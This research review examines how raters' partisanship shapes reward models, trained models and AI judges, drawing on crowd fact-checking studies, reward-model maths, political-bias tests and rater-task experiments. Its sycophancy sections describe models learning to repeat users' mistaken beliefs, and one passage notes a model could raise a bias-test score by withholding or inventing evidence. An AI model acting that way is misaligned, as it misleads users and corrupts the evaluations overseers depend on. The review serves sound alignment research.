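If a crowd scored every article 0.5 points too high, its correlation with the fact-checkers and its area under the curve would not change. Allen and colleagues' data show a trace of overrating, since the best cutoff for calling an article true was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. A developer can correct a uniform error by moving the cutoff, as Allen and colleagues did, if some claims have trustworthy answers to set it by. But moving the cutoff won't help if both parties believe a particular falsehood.

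### Outside the United States

There is very little evidence on balanced crowds outside the United States. La Barbera and colleagues worked in Italy, the Netherlands and Australia, but recruited American raters to judge American politicians.

The best-known success elsewhere is Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking site in Taiwan. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compared its answers with articles from two professional Taiwanese organisations. When the volunteers gave a verifiable answer, it agreed with the professionals' 98.8% of the time. Raters who didn't know which answers came from professionals also rated the two sets about equally objective and persuasive.

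This figure is much higher than any American crowd achieved, but Cofacts is a different kind of crowd. Its volunteers choose which claims to answer, write explanations and often reuse what professionals have already published. One account wrote about 48% of the replies, and eight others wrote another third. Zhao and Naaman did not balance the volunteers by party. Their study shows that a few dedicated amateurs can do reliable work, but it provides little evidence about whether opposing political leanings cancel out.

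Using the American method in other countries would also require deciding which groups to balance. Allen and colleagues point out that the two American parties are about equal in size, and that in other settings a majority might "certify untruths" about a minority. Giving each party equal weight would stop the largest from winning by numbers alone, but it would not ensure that their biases cancel. Suppose a country has three parties, and raters from two of them score a claim 0.8 too high while raters from the third score it 0.6 too low. Equal weights would still leave an error of about 0.33, and the same parties might divide differently on another claim.

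## How does evaluators' partisanship pass into a trained model?

Evaluators' partisanship can pass into a model in two ways. If one party outnumbers the other among the raters, the reward model can learn that party's errors, and the trained model will repeat them to everyone. If raters reward answers that agree with the person asking, the model can instead learn to tell each user what that user's side believes. Researchers have demonstrated many of these steps separately, but there is little direct evidence on the whole path from a partisan judgment about a fact to a false answer from a model.

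### From a choice to a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. A rater sees a question with two answers and picks one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into scores:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the question, y and y′ are the two answers, and P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The reward r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. For example, it turns 0 into 50%.

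Only the difference between the two scores, the reward gap, affects the prediction. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If they match exactly, the gap is

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

Nothing in the formula refers to whether an answer is true, or to who rated it.

Suppose a question about a contested claim has one true answer and one false answer, and the true one favours camp A. In camp A, 90% of raters prefer the true answer, but only 30% do in camp B. If a share *p* of the raters comes from camp A, then P = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*):

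| Share of raters from camp A | Raters who prefer the true answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | +0.94 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 48% | −0.08 |

Training favours the true answer when the two camps supply equal numbers of raters, but it favours the false one when only 30% come from camp A, although no rater has changed their mind. If the camps behave the same way with the roles reversed, a true answer that favours camp B gets a gap of +0.94 from the same 30/70 pool. The reward model would then strongly reward true answers that suit the majority and slightly penalise those that don't.

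More labels would make this worse, because they would give the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With 100 independent labels from the 30/70 pool, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.47 to +0.31, and the chance that most of the labels happen to favour the true answer is roughly three in ten. With 10,000 labels, the interval is −0.12 to −0.04, and that chance is practically zero.

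*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar calculation for raters under stress. If stress moves P from 50% to 53%, the resulting gap is 0.12, which is small for one question but could matter if it recurs across a whole class of questions.

Because a real reward model learns patterns across many questions, its errors on any one question could be smaller or larger than this. If raters reward accuracy on thousands of questions about cooking and chemistry, the reward model may favor accuracy on political questions too. But it may also learn to give high scores to answers that flatter camp B.

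### From a score to an answer

The developer next trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this training:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and β is how hard the training pushes for reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the true one by exp(β × gap).

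If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives the true answer this often:

| Strength of training (β) | Raters 50/50 (gap +0.41) | Raters 30/70 (gap −0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 88% | 40% |
| 10 | 98% | 31% |

At β = 1, the model gives the true answer exactly as often as raters prefer it. Stronger training (a higher β) exaggerates any majority among them, so a 52% majority for the false answer becomes 69% at β = 10. That strength is realistic, since Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained their models at an equivalent setting in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

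The starting model also matters. If it already gave the true answer 99% of the time, the 30/70 pool would lower this only to about 98% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that training has little to amplify when the starting model is confident. Partisan raters can therefore probably do the most damage on claims where the model is unsure, which may also be the claims where developers most need human judgment.

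### What pooling hides

A pool of unsure raters, each with a 60% chance of preferring the true answer, produces the same totals as a pool divided evenly between camps that prefer it 90% and 30% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which rater gave which label can't tell the two pools apart, and so can't predict what would happen if the mix of raters changed.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem hidden context, meaning information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The reward model isn't given users' incomes, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even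 to students who need them.

Hidden context does little harm if it affects all answers in the same way. The researchers proved that the reward model then generally ranks answers by how much raters value them on average. Partisanship doesn't meet this condition, because partisan raters value an answer more or less depending on which side it favours.

They also proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives, provided that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. This ranking can put a false answer first even when most raters prefer the true one. Suppose a policing programme had no effect on crime, and raters compare three answers about how much it reduced crime: "not at all", "by 10%" and "by half". Camp A, with 60% of the raters, opposes the programme and always picks the smaller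 effect. Camp B supports it and likes "by 10%" best, then "by half", then "not at all". The model ranks "by 10%" first, because its Borda count is 0.7 and that of "not at all" is 0.6.

| Answer | Wins against "not at all" | Wins against "by 10%" | Wins against "by half" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (true) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| By 10% | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| By half | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

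Most raters prefer the true answer to either false one, but the reward model gives its highest score to "by 10%" because everyone prefers that answer to "by half". Camp A would have to make up more than two-thirds of the raters for the true answer to score highest. An evenly balanced pool would do worse than this one. Balancing the pool can cancel opposite leans when ratings are averaged, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking when raters only choose between pairs of answers.

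Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In this example, supporters of the programme could give the answer "by 10%" an advantage if they always ranked the true answer last, whatever they thought of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking given by averaging the raters' valuations. A choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the rater felt, so a rater who has checked the evidence counts the same as one who is guessing.

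Developers can sometimes detect hidden context, however. The researchers built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A similar drop could warn a developer that raters are divided by party, though it wouldn't show which party was right.

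### Inconsistent raters

Raters who choose at random are less dangerous than partisan ones because, on average, their choices shrink the gap towards zero but do not reverse it. If a third of the 50/50 pool chose at random, the share preferring the true answer would fall from 60% to 57% and the gap from +0.41 to +0.27.

Inconsistent raters don't always err at random, which is why dropping them from the harm ratings described earlier changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. One rater in that dataset rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

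The 18.6% figure is for judgments of harm, so it is weak evidence about judgments of truth. Instructions for sabotaging a reactor can be both accurate and harmful, and no answer key could show whether the old or the new majority was right about harm. The rate at which labels flip on factual claims could be much higher or lower. For factual claims too, though, a developer can change the majority label, and so the direction of training, just by deciding which raters to keep. A rule that looks neutral, such as removing people who often disagree with the majority, could remove one party's raters more often than the other's.

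### Who the raters are

Very little is publicly known about the politics of the people who rate commercial AI systems. Sana and colleagues describe typical rater pools as convenience samples, made up of whoever was available, and say that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics. Their own experiment used PRISM, which does include them, but they balanced raters by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and not by party.

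According to *Rater State Bias*, raters supplied by vendors may be concentrated in particular regions, and there is little public information about how they are assigned to tasks or whether the same people do both safety labelling and preference ranking. The data that researchers can obtain often lacks even an anonymous ID for each rater. Without one, outsiders can't check whether individual raters consistently prefer answers that favour one side.

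Academic studies suggest that a pool of evaluators is unlikely to be politically balanced by chance. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and aimed for political balance, but still ended up with too few conservatives. In the crowd of fact-checkers studied by La Barbera and colleagues (2024), Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. Republicans therefore made up less than a third of the partisans, few enough for training to favour the false answer in the 90%/30% example above.

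This doesn't show that company pools lean the same way. Many raters may not be American. Even in the panel that Sana and colleagues chose to resemble US adults, only 56 of 145 raters were from the United States, and another 27 were recruited mainly in the United Kingdom. A British rater might have no stake in a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, or might sympathise with one side without belonging to it.

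### Learning each user's side

A model can also pick up partisanship by learning to agree with whoever is asking. Much of the research on this begins with Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five AI assistants and found that a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%.

To see whether human feedback was responsible, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used those features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

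Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. When they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one it scored highest, Claude 2 became less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. It showed some sycophancy before this stage, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

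They also asked crowd workers to choose between answers that corrected a misconception and persuasive answers that endorsed it. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. The result therefore shows that persuasive falsehoods can fool raters, but it doesn't show that raters reward their own side.

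Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. In the simplest case, with gentle training, this happens if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. They generated 64 answers of each kind for a set of mostly factual questions and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as their theory predicts.

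Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also prefer answers that match their own beliefs, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. This second explanation would connect sycophancy to partisanship. The effect should be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, as with the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophantic update. The researchers conjecture this but did not test it.

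If they are right, balancing the parties would not be enough. Suppose users are split evenly between the two camps in the 90%/30% example, rate answers to their own questions, and reveal their side by how they word those questions. The reward model could then learn a gap of +2.20 for camp A's questions and −0.85 for camp B's, and the trained model would give each camp the answers it preferred. If raters from a balanced pool judged answers to other people's questions instead, the gap would be +0.41 for both.

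The newest evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this example assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not sycophantic.

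An exception was users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims, for which the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. This would fit the self-agreement conjecture if Arena voters were defending their own views, but the two datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training a model on them, so their results don't show how much of the preference for agreement a trained model would learn.

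A model can also take a user's side without raters having taught it to. The same researchers gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were not specifically political, but one that reveals the user's politics could plausibly have a similar effect. Finding that a model agrees with both Democrats and Republicans would therefore not prove that partisan raters taught it to.

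### Which links have researchers tested?

The headline experiments show directly that party affects people's judgments of truth, but they didn't test judgments of chatbot answers. The step from raters' choices to reward scores follows from how reward models work. A few experiments have tested whether the political slant of preference data can change a model's behaviour.

*PoliTune* (2024) describes the most deliberate attempt to shift a model's politics with preference data. Its researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on data they had designed to push it to the right, and the model's answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views, moved in that direction. Preference data can therefore carry a political lean into a model, but ordinary raters would presumably produce a much weaker and less consistent signal.

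In a more realistic experiment, Ali and colleagues had participants rate answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using equal numbers from each group. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness, but there was no significant difference in toxicity. So the raters' politics affected the models, but only on the quality that the two groups had rated differently. The experiment did not measure whether the models' answers were true.

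Sana and colleagues tested the effect of the rater pool's make-up more broadly. They trained one model on ratings from all 1,394 PRISM raters and another on ratings from their panel of 145. GPT-5.2 then compared how well the two models' answers fitted 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. The panel's model won 62% of the comparisons, although it had learned from a tenth as much data. Changing the raters can therefore change a model, but this test measured how well the answers fitted the public's values, not how accurate they were.

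The effect of raters' partisanship on a model's accuracy is therefore still an inference. To test it, researchers could have Democrats and Republicans judge the same answers about contested claims, train a copy of the same model on each party's choices, and compare the copies' errors on new claims whose answers are well established. The effect might be small if contested claims make up little of the training data, or if the model had already learned the facts before this training. It might be larger on new or obscure claims, where the model has learned less that could counteract the raters' choices.

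## Do reward models and AI judges lean politically, and are the raters the cause?

Public reward models tend to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, but partisan raters are probably not the only cause. Reward models trained only on true and false statements, mostly about unpolitical subjects, show a similar lean. AI models that judge text in place of people also make political errors, including some that exaggerate human errors and others that a human partisan would be unlikely to make.

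### A lean without political labels

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, such as support for a woman's right to choose an abortion and support for a ban on abortion. The researchers scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the three also differed in their training data and methods.

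This result is what one would expect if left-leaning raters had outnumbered right-leaning ones, but the researchers also trained reward models without any human preferences. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, separately on each of four collections of true and false statements: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. Political content made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

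Nobody in this second experiment chose between political answers, so partisan choices can't have produced the lean. Raters may still have added to the lean of the first three models, but comparing the sizes of the two leans won't show how much the raters added, because different reward models score on different scales. The 12 combinations are also not independent tests, because they all began as Pythia models and any slant in Pythia's original training text could have affected all of them.

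The lean varied by topic and sometimes reversed. In this table, which adds the paper's overall estimate to its estimate for each topic, a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

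Both groups of models favoured the right on taxation, but only the truth-trained group did so on the death penalty. That group also leaned very slightly right on education, healthcare and higher education. The numbers can be compared within a column but not between columns.

### Other possible causes

One possible cause is pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may keep associations from that stage. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by training reward models from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about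 individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships.

The gap was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and levelled off. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. With a third starting model, Qwen, the gap remained even after that much data. Raters can therefore weaken what a model inherits from its starting model but may not remove it.

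Fulay and colleagues did not identify the source of the bias, and Christian and colleagues present pretraining as that source. Their experiments make this more plausible, but they compared values such as freedom and love, which don't correspond neatly to left and right. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier research that points the other way, in which language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. Both findings could be true if pretraining teaches a model to imitate several kinds of writer, and later training for accuracy makes it favour the kind that writes textbooks and encyclopaedias. If those writers also lean left, the model might pick up their politics along with their accuracy, though no one has shown that this happened.

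The test statements could also be responsible. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, while the right-leaning one says that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that just rewarded optimism would score the first one higher. The right-leaning statements were also less distinctly partisan. A small AI model that checked the pairs gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

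Fulay and colleagues did test for a related problem, that the true and false training statements might have differed in style. They trained a simple model using only runs of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the full models on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear relationship to theirs on the other three collections. Crude differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, though subtler ones, or an imbalance in the political statements, might.

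A third possibility is that the evidence supports more of the left-leaning statements. A reward model that learned to recognise well-supported claims would then lean left because it was accurate. This fits the preference-trained models, whose lean was largest on climate change. It fits the truth-trained models less well, because they leaned further left on five other topics, including labour unions and LGBTQ+ rights, than on climate change. Many of the statements on those topics are about what people should do, which evidence alone cannot prove.

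*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to the goals of alignment training instead. If developers ask for answers that are harmless and fair, and the left puts more weight on those qualities, even a politically balanced group of raters who followed the instructions could push a model left. That might help explain the lean in preference-trained models, but it can't easily explain the lean in truth-trained ones, which were never instructed to be harmless.

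### Later tests of the lean

A different test of public reward models gave more mixed results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into a distribution of opinion, and compared it with the answers of 60 social groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People whose party was "Other" or whose income was below $30,000 also ranked high for similarity, while groups with more extreme ideologies ranked low.

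Elle's seven models included UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, and models of those names were also among the three that leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. The results need not conflict. A reward model that gives similar scores to all the answers to a survey question will look most like a group whose members disagree, whichever slogan in a pair it scores higher. Anyone who calls a reward model left-leaning should therefore specify the test. All seven of Elle's models date from 2023, and companies generally keep the reward models behind their current products private, so outsiders can't repeat either test on those newer models.

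Tests of finished assistants have repeatedly found a left lean. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties. The models' answers were closest to the positions of left-leaning parties, especially among larger models, and changed with the language of the questions. This link between size and left lean has now appeared in two countries and in two kinds of model. It fits several of the explanations equally well, because a larger model absorbs both more of the slant in its training text and more facts.

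### Do AI judges copy human partisans?

Developers could avoid partisan error by replacing human raters with AI judges if the judges had no politics. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether language models meet that condition by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on people. Four models from OpenAI and Meta labelled 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as one in favour of a "modern and objective immigration policy", as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. The models saw each statement once without a party name and once under the name of each of four parties.

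Human coders had rated the same statements more positively under the Green Party's name and more negatively under the far-right Freedom Party's, but the names of the two centrist parties didn't affect their ratings. All four names affected the AI models' ratings. In the analysis most like the one used for people, the Green label raised the chance of a positive rating by 46 percentage points for the models and by 22 for the human coders. An analysis that didn't adjust for differences between the statements gave only 14 points for the models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

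Some of this effect may be sensible, since a vague promise of a modern immigration policy probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. A judge of whether a claim is true has less reason to use the party label, because the claim's accuracy doesn't depend on which party makes it. The models were mostly consistent when they repeated the task, so averaging more of their labels would not have removed the effect.

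Other studies have found errors that don't look like human partisanship. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. In *Ideology as a Problem* (Xia, Tang and Li, 2026), Qwen-2.5-7B labelled nearly every tweet left-wing, including one that said only stronger border control could restore order. A left-wing person would be more likely to see neutral writing as right-wing instead. A model's political opinions therefore don't reliably predict the direction of its labelling errors.

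Xia and colleagues fixed much of the problem without retraining Qwen. They used a fifth of the human labels to fit a small correction to the model's output, which raised its agreement with the human labels from 45% to 66%. If the people who labelled the tweets had shared a partisan error, the correction would have added that error to the output, and the higher agreement would have looked like an improvement.

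A reluctance to assign strong opinions can also look like a political lean. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which human annotators had marked as opposed. The models put the figure at 28%, 44% and 44%, and labelled many of the remaining opponents as taking no side. With different instructions, the highest figure was still only 54%. Since most of the tweets opposed abortion, a model that avoided all strong labels would undercount opponents in much the same way as one that favoured abortion rights. Testing the models on mostly supportive tweets would help separate the two explanations.

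Kotte also shows that a correct total can hide these errors. One model estimated that 43% of a set of tweets were hate speech, exactly matching the share in the human labels. But it had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two kinds of error canceled out. A developer who checked only whether an AI judge rejected the expected share of claims could miss partisan errors for the same reason.

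Combining several AI judges may not help as much as combining people from both parties. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their different politics: Grok-4.1 as the most right-leaning, GPT-4.1-mini as the most left-leaning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. They agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But they heavily penalised the right-leaning answer in a test using sample answers written to be clearly left-leaning, clearly right-leaning or balanced. If that is an error, all three judges shared it, so balancing the panel could not remove it.

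These studies mostly concern labels for tone or ideology. The best evidence on verdicts about truth comes from AI assistants that check posts on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's replies agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of posts and Perplexity's on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64%. The two assistants gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. Wack and Warren cite later figures from the same research. On 188 posts, the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

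An AI judge can come close to a professional in overall agreement, but that measure can't show whether AI judges repeat human partisan errors about facts.

### Asking users, and asking other models

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public how slanted models' answers seemed, rather than testing the models' opinions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the study, in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers side by side without knowing which models had written them. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly every model's answer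 as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the strongest part of this evidence, because partisan bias alone should have led Democrats to see less of a lean, or the opposite one. But the study measured how slanted the answers seemed, and most of its topics involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve, so it doesn't show that the models made more factual errors in one direction. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, but an answer can become more neutral without becoming more accurate.

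AI companies have started to publish tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
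- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models, of which o3 had the worst score, 0.138. Strongly worded liberal questions increased bias more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, so any bias it failed to detect when writing answers could also have affected its grading.

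Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one to argue for a position and one to argue against it. A model's score is the share of pairs in which the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds the two responses similarly helpful. According to Fortune, the scores for these 2025 models were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Later models may score differently.

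As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so the two models would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most over Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

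### The government's two standards

The US government now requires the language models it buys to follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memorandum from the head of the White House budget office, sets them out to implement President Trump's July order. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put scientific inquiry and historical accuracy first, and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must be nonpartisan and that its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

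New federal contracts for language models must include these principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt. At a minimum, a seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, and can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum doesn't specify a test or a passing score. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

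The rules are still in force. The Department of Energy (2026) added them to its procurement guidance in May. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists them as expiring on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends them.

### One claim, two tests

One of the few political items that Fulay and colleagues found in their science questions asked what is primarily to blame for recent global warming. The answer was "human actions". That is the scientific consensus, but it is also a contested claim in American politics, and two tests could grade the same answers in opposite ways:

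| Answer | Test of truth | Test of equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause | Pass | Fail |
| Human activity and natural cycles are equally likely causes | Fail | Pass |

Anthropic's method could run into this conflict if one request in a pair asked for an argument that humans are the main cause and the other asked for an argument that natural cycles are. The grading rules for arguments cover persuasiveness and evidence, such as reputable statistics and expert testimony. An honest model would have much more of that evidence for the first argument, so the grader might reasonably call the first response better and mark the pair as uneven. The model could raise its score by withholding evidence from the first response or inventing some for the second. The rules cover accuracy only for explanations, analysis and advice.

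OpenAI's test largely avoids the problem because it penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But the grader still has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, and for a factual claim that means judging what the evidence shows. A grader that wrongly treated the cause of global warming as an open question would penalise the correct answer.

The government's memorandum leaves that decision to whoever applies it, because it doesn't specify which principle takes priority. One official could accept the first answer under the truth-seeking principle, while another could object to it as partisan. A balanced answer on whether the United States should tax carbon emissions would satisfy both principles, because that question is partly about values.

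## Which changes to the evaluator's task reduce partisan error?

Paying evaluators to be accurate, or just asking them to be, has more experimental support than any other change to their task. Having evaluators search for evidence has less support but is closer to what paid AI annotators could do. Researchers have tested these changes on news articles, headlines and survey questions, not on AI answers, and almost always with Americans.

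### Searching for evidence

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, asked American crowd workers to rate how misleading 374 news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The articles came from the two crowd studies that had reached opposite conclusions, by Allen and colleagues and by Godel and colleagues. The researchers later dropped six with dead links. They randomly gave each worker one of three tasks:

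- skim the article for about a minute, then rate it
- skim it, search for evidence for up to five minutes, paste a link to the best evidence, then rate it
- skim it, look at up to four links that the searchers had found, then rate it

The links in the third task included the ones most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each task, 18 people from each of these groups rated every article.

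| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for 109 political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of research brought the two sides closer together. More careful rating would also raise the correlation, but it can't explain much of the increase. Given how closely individual raters agreed, the ratings of two random groups of 18 would have correlated at about 0.93 without research and 0.94 when raters did their own searches.

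To measure accuracy, the researchers had four journalists rate the articles and tested how well different panels predicted the ratings of a journalist who wasn't on the panel. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73. Panels of sixteen or more lay raters who did their own searches predicted the remaining journalist's ratings better than the three journalists did. This comparison is fairer than Allen and colleagues' main one because both kinds of panel predict the same person's ratings. The threshold of sixteen is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 53.

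The result doesn't hold for the political articles. Even 54 raters couldn't match three journalists on those, and it took about 15 to match two, whether or not the raters did their own searches. Research made liberals and conservatives agree more but didn't bring the panel closer to the journalists. One reason may be that liberal and conservative leans already cancel out in a balanced panel, so reducing them doesn't change the panel's average much. But research also barely improved a single rater's correlation with a journalist, from 0.42 to 0.43. With only 109 articles, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

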